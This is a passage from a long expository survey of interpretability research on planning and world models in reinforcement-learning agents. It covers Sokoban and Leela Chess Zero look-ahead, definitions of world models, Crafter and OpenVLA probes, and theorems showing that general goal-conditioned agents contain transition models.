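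The account also helped researchers fix a failure. The agent had trained only on small boards, and the activations fade as a path gets longer, so it failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15. Multiplying the weights that update its memory by 1.2 let it solve them up to 25 × 25. This fix makes the account more convincing than if it had only fit the cases it came from.

Four other agents trained from different random starting points developed similar path channels and extension weights. In the main agent, the connections that let one direction suppress the others had formed after about 19 million steps, less than 1% of its training. The explanation is incomplete because the researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels and do not know how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another.

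### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network takes a position and directly outputs a probability for every legal move. It is a 15-layer transformer with a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares.

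The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, in order to avoid positions where simple patterns are enough. They then looked for information about the third move, which is the player's own next move after the opponent's reply. They found three kinds of evidence:

- They replaced the activations for one square with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this in the tenth layer, for the square where the third move would end, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. That is enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the one where the first move ends, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.
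- One attention head often carries information from the square where the third move ends to the square where the first one ends. Setting the single number that controls this link to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.
- A probe that scores pairs of squares identified where the third move would end with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained network.

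The network therefore uses information about a later move to choose the present one, at least in difficult tactical positions. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play, which matters for the second condition of planning. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that it considers alternative sequences of moves. The network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but its look-ahead varied greatly between positions.

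Leela is weaker evidence than the Sokoban agent of what reward alone can produce because, like AlphaZero's network, it learned to match the results of searches. In Leela's case, an earlier network guided those searches. Leela's training did not include labels for the third move, but training a network to reproduce a search's choices strongly favors learning to look ahead.

Look-ahead does not always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed activations from each layer of Leela straight to the part of the network that chooses a move. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the correct move, but the full network played a different one. In 97% of the 8,648 such cases they collected, the network's value estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose.

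The look-ahead seemed to be working in these puzzles. The link between the two squares still affected the probability of the correct move, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. The correct moves were mostly checks and captures, often with a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that late layers favour safe play and override the solution.

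To test this, they shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had missed. This supports their explanation, but puzzles tend to reward aggressive moves, so a general push towards aggression could raise the score without restoring a solution the network had already found. On another set of puzzles, the network with the same shift also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before.

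On the missed puzzles, the search used in training devoted 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so the training target does not explain the errors. Such positions are probably rare in training, where preferring safe moves usually works. In terms of the three conditions, the network can form and perhaps evaluate a good plan but still fail to act on it.

### Heuristics and grid-shaped networks

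A sceptic could accept these experiments and still say that the Sokoban agent has only learned heuristics, such as going straight where possible, turning at walls and favouring the most active direction. Some of the agent's behaviour fits this description. It can miss a shortcut when a wall disappears, and a small change to an obstacle's shape sometimes changes the agent's route for no apparent reason.

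Ordinary search algorithms also consist of simple steps, so whether the agent plans depends on what its rules achieve together. They join up paths on boards the agent has never encountered, abandon dead ends and find ways around new walls. They also work with five or six boxes, although the agent trained only with four. Memorised responses to familiar patterns would not explain this. There is strong evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them, but more limited evidence that it evaluates them. The circuit explains how the network rejects a path that hits a wall, but a wall is the simplest kind of obstacle. On the board with the blocked corridor, the agent could not get behind the box, and a negative activation at a wall would not detect that by itself.

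The objection about the grid is harder to answer. The plan was neither labelled nor targeted in training, but the designers built in the grid that the network uses to represent it. They gave the network a separate set of activations for each square and made it use the same small set of weights at every square. Once it has learned that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right, it can apply this across the whole board. A general-purpose network would first have to learn which activations belong to neighbouring squares.

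Bush and colleagues varied the agent's design to see how much of it was necessary. An agent with nine recurrent layers and one round of computation per move solved 94.2% of unfamiliar levels, and one with a single layer and nine rounds solved 84.9%. Probes and interventions gave similar evidence of plans in both. The researchers also found preliminary evidence of plans in a 24-block network with no memory. Its probes for boxes were most accurate around the tenth block and those for the agent's path around the sixteenth, which may mean that the network computes where the boxes should go first. Planning in Sokoban therefore does not depend on repeated rounds or on recurrence, but all these networks process the board as a grid.

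Leela does not have that restriction, because attention can link any two squares directly. But it still keeps separate activations for each square, and its input includes information about which squares a piece could reach in one move. Probes of the Craftax agent, another transformer, gave no clear evidence of planned goals.

The games are also unusually favourable to planning. In Sokoban and chess, the player sees the whole board and every move has a definite result. ForageWorld's agents saw very little of their arena, and training on reward alone did not even produce a linearly decodable encoding of position. Bush and colleagues report preliminary evidence of planning in a version of Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the agent, but that game is also played on a grid. They leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan without that convenient structure.

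## When a representation counts as a world model

The Sokoban network's weights encode what a push does to a box, while the blind agents' maps encode only where things are. Whether either counts as a world model depends on the definition.

### Three definitions

The weakest definition requires only a state representation, meaning that a simple probe can recover the current state of the world from the network's activations. Reinforcement-learning researchers usually also require a transition model. As Melanie Mitchell explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), such a model predicts the next state from the current state and an action.

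Mitchell also describes a scale of models that Jacob Andreas proposed. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a simulator can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier.

In their 2025 paper on the term "world model", Li and colleagues set out stricter conditions, but only for representations of state. They leave the effects of actions to future work. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera turns the state of the room, w, into an image x = α(w). The first part of the network turns the image into activations z = f₁(x), and the rest turns those into motor commands y = f₂(z). The candidate world model, m, is the robot's position on a floor plan. The conditions are:

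- The activations *contain* a world model if a simple function g recovers m from them, so that g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w). Here φ is a simple or humanly understandable rule that gives the correct m for each state of the world.
- The model is *learned* if no comparably simple function h recovers m directly from the input, as h(x) = g(f₁(x)) would.
- It is *emergent* if no comparably simple function h recovers m from the output, as h(f₂(z)) = g(z) would.
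- It is *causal* if m determines some aspect of the output, so that k(f₂(z)) = ψ(g(z)). The function k picks out that aspect, which must vary with the input.
- It is *causally complete* if m determines the whole output, so that f₂(z) = ψ(g(z)).

The equations need to hold only approximately. A model that meets the conditions in some situations but not in others is *local*.

Probes on the raw input test the second condition, and interventions test the fourth. The third condition is stricter than the usual meaning of "emergent", because it excludes features that are obvious from the network's output, such as the action an agent is about to take, even if nobody labelled them.

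### A thermostat, a lookup table and a ball tracker

Three invented agents show how the definitions differ. The first is a thermostat with a metal strip that bends as the room warms and turns off the heater at 20 °C. The bend is a state representation of the temperature, but nothing in the device encodes how quickly the heater warms the room. The bend determines the output completely, and nobody could work out the exact temperature from whether the heater is on, so it meets all the stricter conditions except "learned". It fails that one because the temperature was already the input.

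The second agent plays tic-tac-toe from a table that lists the best reply to every possible sequence of moves. Suppose the agent has one unit for each row, and only the unit for the current row is active. In principle, a linear function can recover any fact about the board from these units. For example, it can recover whether the centre is occupied by giving a weight of 1 to every row where it is and 0 to the others. But fitting a probe on half the rows would not determine the weights for the other half, so the probe would fail on held-out positions.

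The table also fails the "learned" condition, because marks in tic-tac-toe never move or change, so a weighted sum of the moves already shows who occupies each square. In Othello, discs change colour, so a weighted sum is not enough, and an impossibly large table could pass. For such cases, Li and colleagues suggest a further check: replace the first part of the network with a random function. If the table's rows were assigned to positions at random, a linear function could recover the board just as well, so the table's units contribute nothing.

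The third agent is a network that moves a paddle and tracks a ball's position and velocity but cannot predict a bounce. If the ball is at height 2 and falls 3 units per step, adding its velocity to its height puts it at −1, below the floor. A ball that bounces without losing speed would be at height 1.

| Agent | State representation | Transition model | Conditions of Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
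| Thermostat | Yes | No | Fails "learned" |
| Lookup table | Only on paper | No | Fails "learned" |
| Ball tracker | Yes | Not for bounces | Can meet all of them |

The ball tracker can therefore have a causally complete world model by the strictest definition of state and still lack a working transition model. Bounces are a better test for a transition model than the motion between them. Until the ball bounces, its next position is a weighted sum of its current position and velocity, so a linear probe could predict it even if the network never did.

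### What the critic in Crafter learned

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) looked for an agent's knowledge of its environment's rules without using probes. They trained an actor-critic agent on Crafter, a Minecraft-like game closely related to Craftax. The agent earned 1 point the first time it reached each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond, and gained or lost 0.1 with each change in health. It had no memory of earlier steps.

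After 10 billion steps of training, the researchers froze the agent. They then edited its observations, for example by removing a pickaxe from its inventory or turning every visible diamond into stone, and recorded how the critic's value estimate changed. Before each test, they decided how the estimates should compare if the critic had learned the relevant rule:

| Expected result | Share of scenes |
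|---|---|
| A diamond in view with an iron pickaxe in the inventory gets the highest estimate of the four combinations | 95.6% |
| Iron in view with a stone pickaxe gets the highest estimate of the four | 87.7% |
| A ripe plant gets a higher estimate than an unripe one | 99.3% |
| Seeing water adds most when health and water reserves are both low | 82.3% |
| Seeing a cow adds most when health and food reserves are both low | 83.2% |

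If the critic's estimates were random, the expected combination would rank first in only 25% of the diamond and iron tests, and the ripe plant would rank first half the time.

The critic did not show the same pattern for stone, which the agent can mine only with a wooden pickaxe. When stone was in view, adding that pickaxe typically lowered the critic's estimate. Naderi and colleagues attribute this to the critic using a full inventory as a sign that few rewards remain, a useful shortcut because each achievement is rewarded only once and the agent cannot remember which ones it has reached. When they swapped the inventories of an early and a late scene from the same episode, the later inventory lowered the estimate in both scenes for 89.1% of episodes.

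The shortcut makes the other results harder to interpret. It is a sensible prediction because an agent with a pickaxe has normally already earned the reward for making one, but placing a pickaxe in the inventory leaves that reward available. The edits show that the critic's estimate depends on the inventory. They do not show that the critic has correctly learned what the inventory does, because a learned association could produce the same dependence.

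Naderi and colleagues argue that a critic that had learned only correlations would give a higher estimate for any diamond, whether or not the agent could mine it. This rules out a simple correlation between diamonds and reward, but a critic could also associate reward with facing a diamond with an iron pickaxe in the inventory, because reward regularly followed that combination in training. It could learn this without encoding that the diamond will move from the ground to the inventory.

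The diamond test does not even require a combination. Suppose a scene is worth 0.2, a diamond always adds 0.3, and a pickaxe always adds 0.1. The four estimates are then 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, with the expected one on top, although the pickaxe has no bearing on the diamond's value. A better measure is how much more a diamond adds when the agent has the pickaxe:

[V(diamond, pickaxe) − V(no diamond, pickaxe)] − [V(diamond, no pickaxe) − V(no diamond, no pickaxe)]

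In the example, this difference is zero. The inventory shortcut makes the simple explanation less likely, because extra items usually lower the estimate, but the reported percentage doesn't rule that explanation out. The water and food tests compare differences of this kind. In 98.5% of scenes with low health, seeing water added more to the estimate when water reserves were empty than when they were full. For cows and food, the figure was 99.8%. These results are the study's best evidence that the critic combines information about the surroundings with information about the agent's condition.

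The agent's behaviour also fits its value estimates. In 69% of episodes it walked into lava, which ended the game without a penalty. Its food, water or energy was almost always low by then, so it was likely to lose health soon. Even if it regained a lost point of health 20 steps later, the discounted rewards would add up to a small loss of about 0.018 (−0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ −0.018). When the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava.

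None of this requires the critic to predict the next state. Like the Q-learner in the corridor, it can learn that low reserves precede losses without encoding the steps in between. Changes in value can show which conditions matter for future reward, but they cannot distinguish actions that lead to different scenes of equal value, as in the maze with a single goal. To establish that the network has a transition model, researchers would have to show that it distinguishes the outcomes of actions even when their values are equal.

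### State changes in OpenVLA

In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) looked for transitions more directly. OpenVLA is a 7-billion-parameter model that takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. Molinari and colleagues describe its training as "policy-based reinforcement learning" because they consider imitation a special case of it.

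OpenVLA, the robot-control model introduced in *OpenVLA* (2024), was trained without reward. Its developers started from a pretrained vision-language model and trained it on 970,000 robot demonstrations. They divided each dimension of movement into 256 bins and trained the model to predict which bins the demonstrator's action fell into. The model's representations are therefore evidence about pretraining and imitation, not about reward.

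The researchers represented each scene by e, the average of the model's embeddings of the image patches (the lists of numbers that the model computes from each part of the image before further processing). They subtracted the current scene from the scene K steps later:

Δe = e(t + K) − e(t)

They then trained probes to predict this difference from the model's activations at time t. Subtracting was a good idea because consecutive images are nearly identical, so a probe could predict the next image well just by copying the current one.

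Across four sets of tasks, the best probes had an R² of 0.09 to 0.18 when predicting one step ahead and 0.52 to 0.67 when predicting 30 steps ahead. They did better than probes that received only the current embeddings. This advantage was less consistent in an early version of OpenVLA, which suggests that training contributed to it.

The results show that the activations help predict what will happen next, but activations can do this without encoding a transition model. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model of the environment, which predicts what would follow from any sequence of actions, from a model of the agent and environment together, which predicts only what happens when this agent acts.

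In their example, a hidden variable is either 0 or 1. One action resets it at random, the other leaves it alone, and every step gives a noisy clue about its value. Suppose the clues are right 80% of the time. If the agent keeps leaving the variable alone and the clues agree, the probability of the more likely value rises from 0.8 to 0.94 to 0.985 and keeps rising, so a full model of the environment needs infinitely many states. But if the agent always resets the variable after leaving it alone once or twice, a model with five states can predict everything that happens.

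Molinari and colleagues studied only what happens when the robot follows its usual behaviour. Suppose a robot always carries a bowl to a plate. Activations that encode "about to lift the bowl" would help a probe predict the scene 30 steps later, even if the network had no information about the results of dropping the bowl or pushing it aside. The activations may also encode the chosen movement, which the baseline lacked. A stronger test would try several actions from the same scene and check whether the activations predict each outcome. The researchers also did no interventions, because averaging over the image patches made them impractical.

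### IRIS and DIAMOND

For comparison, engineers train some networks specifically to predict an environment. IRIS and DIAMOND learn to generate the next frames of a video game from earlier frames and the player's actions, and agents can then practise inside the generated game. Both networks are transition models by design, though they may be inaccurate.

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, used linear probes to find out what they encode about the state of two Atari games, Breakout and Pong. These are the best R² scores for Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks:

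| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A negative R² means the probe did worse than always guessing the average. The networks had therefore made the ball much easier to find. The near-perfect results for the paddle and score are not evidence of learning, because a linear probe could read both from the pixels. In Li and colleagues' terms, only the ball's position can count as learned.

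IRIS compresses each frame into 16 symbols, then passes them to a transformer that predicts what comes next. Probes could already recover the ball's horizontal position after compression with an R² of 0.83, and the transformer raised this by only 0.02. The transformer may have encoded the ball's motion instead, but probes for the ball's position in a single frame would not show this.

Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations along the probes' directions. Larger shifts changed the predicted frames more, with correlations of at least 0.96. This is weaker evidence than the interventions on the Sokoban agent, because Zhang reports neither a comparison with random directions nor whether the ball moved to the predicted place.

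Finding a feature in a network trained to predict video game frames is no reason to expect it in an agent that learns only from reward. To generate the next frame, the network must represent the ball's position even when it makes no difference to the player's best action, whereas an agent trained on reward can sometimes use other information instead.

In Pong, for example, the computer opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier findings that agents trained on reward use the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is. Hiding the opponent or changing how it moves makes them play worse. A probe for the ball's height might score well on such an agent even though the agent is tracking the paddle.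 IRIS and DIAMOND, in contrast, have to generate both the ball and the paddle.

### Local rules and new combinations

Sceptics suspect that many supposed world models are collections of narrow rules. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), Mitchell discusses evidence that Othello-GPT computes its board this way. One unit is active when a player has just moved to square A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is sometimes wrong, but combining it with many others gives a result that is almost always right.

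Mitchell accepts that the board representation is causal but doubts that it is abstract or efficient enough to resemble a human model of the game. A large network can store an enormous number of narrow rules, so it can perform very well on familiar problems and still fail on sufficiently new ones.

A representation can consist of simple, local rules and still count as a world model. The Sokoban network's rules are also local, but they apply everywhere on the board, whereas the Othello rule about A4 covers only one part of the Othello board. Researchers can test how widely a rule applies by combining familiar elements in ways that training left out.

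Suppose an agent learns to open doors with keys of the same colour. There are ten colours, and training includes yellow keys and yellow doors but never both together. An agent that compares colours and an agent with a separate rule for each pair could behave identically during training. When tested with a yellow key and a yellow door, the first will open the door, but the second will have no rule for that pair.

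Blüml and colleagues ran similar tests on agents trained with several reinforcement-learning methods. They altered 17 Atari games in about 30 ways, mostly to make them easier. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the cars do not move. In a version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball approaches the agent. Every kind of agent did worse overall on the altered games, though one with a larger image network, IMPALA, still scored above expert humans on average. The researchers also tested 128 people, who adapted far better than the agents after practising the original games for only 10 to 15 minutes.

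In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found sharper failures in robot-control models, including versions of OpenVLA trained further on the family of tasks Molinari and colleagues used. The models succeeded on over 90% of the standard tasks. When the researchers moved the objects far enough, OpenVLA's success rate fell to zero, and the arm reached to where the object had been in training. In another test, a model could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when instructed to do both in sequence.

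This makes it less plausible that these versions of OpenVLA have a general transition model, but it does not refute Molinari and colleagues' probe results. Their main results came from OpenVLA before the further training, and they found weaker evidence of state changes in the further-trained versions.

An agent can fail a test for reasons other than lacking a world model. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell describes a Breakout agent whose performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle up or down by a few pixels. The agent may never have learned how a ball bounces, or its image network may have failed to recognise the paddle in its new place. An agent could also represent the new situation correctly but have no suitable action for it.

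A network that uses narrow rules can still have a world model. Li and colleagues accept that a world model may explain only part of a network's behaviour, with heuristics responsible for the rest. Mitchell thinks people probably use a mixture too.

Probes and interventions can help separate these explanations if researchers also apply them to the new combinations. In the altered version of Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle no longer follows the ball on its way to the agent. A probe trained on the ordinary game could show whether its estimate of the ball's height in the altered game still follows the ball or stays with the paddle. If it stays with the paddle, the agent's activations probably never contained a separate estimate of the ball's height. If it follows the ball but the agent still misses, the problem lies in how the agent uses the information.

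## What theorems say about world models in capable agents

A theorem can cover every agent that meets its conditions, whatever its architecture or training, whereas probes and interventions examine one network at a time. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) proves such a theorem for agents that can achieve many different goals. If we can choose such an agent's goals and watch what it does, we can work out approximately where each of its actions leads. We can recover this transition model even if the designers never gave the agent one.

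### The conditions and the error bound

The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and its transition probabilities stay the same over time.
- The agent observes the full state and has at least two actions. From any state, some sequence of actions can lead to any other state.
- The agent is goal-conditioned, which means that it receives a goal as input and acts to reach it. It is also deterministic, so the same goal and history always produce the same action.
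- For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals the agent must complete in sequence. A sub-goal can require a certain state or action now, at the next step or at any later time. Goals can also offer alternatives. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

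The failure rate δ is relative to the best possible agent. If that agent achieves a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 45% of the time.

Let P be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For any n greater than 1, Theorem 1 guarantees that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time (P = 0.5), the bound on the error is:

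| Goal depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| 501 | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| 5,001 | 0.011 | 0.032 |

An agent's policy must therefore reflect P closely even if the agent is only a tenth as likely to succeed as the best possible one, provided it maintains this ratio on very long goals.

The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01, n is 51 and δ is 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.021, which is twice the probability itself. Such an agent does not have to distinguish an event that happens once in a hundred tries from one that never happens. If an action always has the same result, P(1 − P) is zero and the estimate is exact.

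Few of the agents researchers have probed come close to meeting these conditions. The Sokoban agent has one fixed goal. The blind navigation agents receive goals, but each goal is a single point in a building. The theorem neither implies nor rules out a transition model in either case.

### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof turns a question about probability into a choice between two goals. For example, a robot pushes a stiff door that opens with probability P on each push. It pushes ten times, starting from the closed door each time. We give it the goal of either turning left now and then opening the door at most k times, or turning right now and then opening it more than k times.

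The robot cannot influence how often the door opens. All it can do is bet on the likelier outcome by turning left or right at the start. If P is 0.3, the chances are:

| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |

The best agent switches from right to left at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 3/10 = 0.3. At P = 0.5 it would switch at k = 5. More pushes give a finer estimate but also make the goal deeper, because each push adds two sub-goals (pushing the door and getting the required result). Ten pushes need a depth of 21.

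An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. With δ = 0.4, the robot needs only 60% of the best chance, so it could already turn left at k = 2, since 0.38 is 62% of 0.62. It could not turn left at k = 1 or right at k = 3. The switching point is therefore 2 or 3, and the estimate is 0.2 or 0.3.

The assumption that every state is reachable means that the robot can always get back to the door if it has unlimited time, so the difficulty of the journey does not affect which alternative is better. The method uses only the robot's first move, and it repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and result.

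For each transition, the proof uses only about as many goals as there are attempts, so the agent does not need to be good at every goal of depth n. But those goals are close to direct questions about the transition. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) object in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that the class of goals "feels unnatural". The conclusion is less surprising than it first sounds, because an agent that always bets correctly on how often the door will open has to reflect that frequency somehow.

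Longer goals can loosen the bound, because they give a real agent more chances to make mistakes. The table above leaves this out by holding δ fixed. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of ruining the whole task at each attempt. A goal of depth 501 involves 250 attempts, and the robot would get through all of them without a mistake only 8% of the time. For P = 0.5, the bound would then be 0.11 instead of 0.033. The best bound for this robot, about 0.083, comes from goals with 100 attempts. The bound is a worst case, though, and a robot that chooses its first move well and blunders later still reveals the right switching point.

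### Agents with only immediate goals

For goals of depth 1, the formula gives no useful bound. Richens and colleagues therefore asked whether agents that optimize only for the next step can do without a world model, or whether the proof just does not cover them.

Theorem 2 shows that if an agent is optimal at goals of the form "be in one of these states after your next action", its policy puts no limits on any individual transition probability. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal for every immediate goal, whatever those effects are, so any policy is compatible with any value of P between 0 and 1.

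The choices of such an agent can still show that one action is at least as likely as another to lead to a given group of states, but not how likely either action is to do so. The either-or goals in Theorem 1 overcome this limit by comparing a transition with itself over many attempts.

### The experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each amount of random behaviour, from 500 to 10,000 steps. They then recovered the transition probabilities from the agents' choices and compared them with the true ones.

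| Training steps | Mean error, goal depth 10 | Mean error, goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantees for them. The method still worked. Its error was smaller for agents that could handle deeper goals on average, and it shrank with depth at roughly the rate the theorem predicts. This is encouraging because no realistic agent will be good at every goal.

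But the agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from experience and planned with those estimates. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent known to have one, but it does not test whether a model-free agent would acquire one.

Most of the remaining error was probably in the agents' own models, so asking about deeper goals could not remove it. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03, which is close to the error in the last row. Errors in the agents' models would also explain why greater depth hardly helped with the agents that had only 500 steps of experience.

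### Random policies and partial observation

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of the assumptions. The first extension covers agents that choose at random, as many agents trained with policy-gradient methods do. For these agents, the method uses the point at which the other first move becomes more probable, rather than the point at which the agent switches.

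This works only if δ is below 0.5, because an agent that tosses a coin over every either-or goal has at least half the best chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing. The bound is also looser than for a deterministic agent. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 501, it is 0.046 instead of 0.033.

Cifuentes also simplified the goals. The original goals combine a huge number of alternatives. For example, "exactly three openings in ten pushes" can happen in 120 different orders, each of which counts as a separate alternative. With the simplified goals, the agent chooses between just two sequences, such as opening the door once or failing to open it several times in a row. Richens and colleagues used goals of this kind in their experiment but did not prove as strong a bound. If P = 0.3, the chance of one opening is 0.3, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.343, and the chance of four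 is 0.240. The best agent therefore prefers three failures to one opening, and one opening to four failures. Those two choices alone show that P lies between 0.276 and 0.318. For deterministic agents with δ below 0.5, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n.

The extension to partial observation is harder to interpret. According to the theorem, we can recover the transition probabilities even if all states look the same to the agent. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and explains that the goals have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the door and push it as often as necessary. After its first move, the agent can ignore its observations and still have the best possible chance of achieving the goal. It can even achieve a goal without being able to detect that it has.

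The result therefore has little to do with the beliefs and maps that researchers have found in recurrent agents. An agent could satisfy the theorem without keeping track of where it is, as long as it makes the right bet at the start. Cifuentes notes that the guarantee would fail if the goals referred to observations instead of true states, and might also fail with a time penalty. This version does not settle what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables, a question Richens and colleagues had left open. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also extends the theorem to agents that face uncertainty.

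### How much one reward reveals

Most agents trained with reinforcement learning pursue one reward instead of a long list of goals. Harwood and colleagues calculated how much the best policy for a single reward reveals about a fully observed environment. They imagine an observer who at first considers all possible transition probabilities equally plausible, and who then learns which policy is optimal. For any reward that depends on the state and is not the same everywhere, the observer gains exactly

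(number of states) × log₂(number of actions) bits.

The proof uses two facts. Almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy, and each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments because we could swap the action labels in any state. Learning which policy is optimal is therefore like learning the result of a fair draw among all policies, and the formula gives the number of bits needed to record that result.

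In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. A full transition model has 1,900 independent probabilities, so a single reward provides very little information about it. The words "almost every" also exclude most of the mazes and board games in this field, where actions have deterministic results and several policies are often equally good.

### Value equivalence

Q-values reveal more than a policy does, because they also show how much better one action is than another. Even so, as in the maze with a single goal, different transition models can produce exactly the same Q-values, a problem known as value equivalence. A second goal can help. Suppose two cells in the maze are both two steps from goal A, while one is a single step from goal B and the other is three steps from it. If a goal d steps away is worth γ^d and γ is 0.9, the values are:

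| Cell | Value for goal A | Value for goal B |
|---|---|---|
| One step from B | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Three steps from B | 0.81 | 0.729 |

Once the agent also has Q-values for goal B, we can tell the two cells apart.

Model-based agents can have this problem too. Letcher and colleagues point out that MuZero learns a model that only has to give the right values, so its training doesn't guarantee that the model matches the real environment.

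When each action has only one possible result, ties like the one in the maze are the only obstacle. Letcher and colleagues proved that in a finite environment of this kind, the exact Q-values for one goal determine every transition for almost any reward function. The maze is an exception because nearly all its cells have the same reward, zero. Adding a small random amount to each cell's reward would break the ties. But the resulting differences in value may be tiny, and no method can guarantee the right answer once the errors in the Q-values reach half the smallest difference.

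The problem is harder when actions have random outcomes. Suppose an action can lead to three places, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 for some goal, and its expected value is 0.5. The action might always lead to the place worth 0.5, or it might lead to each of the other two half the time. The action's expected value for a second goal, for which only the place worth 0.5 has any value, would distinguish these two cases.

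In general, each goal supplies one equation, and the unknowns are the probabilities of the possible next states. Letcher and colleagues therefore require at least as many goals as states, and the goals must span the state space, meaning that their rewards together can distinguish any two mixtures of states. One goal for each state is the simplest way to meet this requirement. Once it is met, the exact Q-values determine the transition probabilities for almost every policy or discount factor. Fewer goals are needed if each action can lead to only a few known states. With N such states, N − 1 goals are usually enough. In some environments with four or more states, training on one goal can never identify the transitions, even with many discount factors or policies.

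### P-learning

To extract a model in practice, Letcher and colleagues introduced P-learning, which reverses Q-learning. Instead of adjusting Q-values to fit the environment, the algorithm keeps the agent's Q-values fixed and adjusts a model P̂ of the environment to fit them. It minimises

L = ½ × average of [ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a)(r_g(s′) + γV_g(s′)) − Q_g(s, a) ]²

The sum runs over possible next states, and the average covers goals g, states and actions. V_g(s′) is the agent's estimate of the next state's value for goal g. The loss is zero if the model predicts exactly the next states that would explain the agent's Q-values. The researchers also need the agent's policy and the reward function for each goal.

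If several models fit equally well, the basic version of P-learning returns the one closest to its starting guess. Part of the extracted model then comes from the researchers' starting guess rather than from the agent.

Letcher and colleagues first tested P-learning on FourRooms, a small grid of connected rooms. One goal was enough to recover the transitions almost perfectly when moves were deterministic. They used four goals when wind could push the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could teleport at random.

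Their main experiment used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. They trained model-free agents to bring the fingertip to four positions, rewarding them only for arriving. Their theorems for such continuous environments generally require far more than four goals. The agents' Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the model that P-learning extracted from them had an error of only 0.00012.

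P-learning depends on how the Q-values at one step relate to those at the next. These relations can be nearly right even when the Q-values themselves are far from the truth, because small inconsistencies between steps can add up to a large error. If γ is 0.99, for example, a constant error of 0.01 per step produces a total error of 1.

The extracted model was also useful for other tasks. The researchers trained new policies entirely inside it and then tested them in the real simulation. The policies were close to optimal at reaching a point twice as far away as any training goal, bending the joints to particular angles, and turning the joints at a particular speed. The speed result is the most impressive, since the original agent's rewards had depended only on position. But the original agent did not perform any of these tasks itself.

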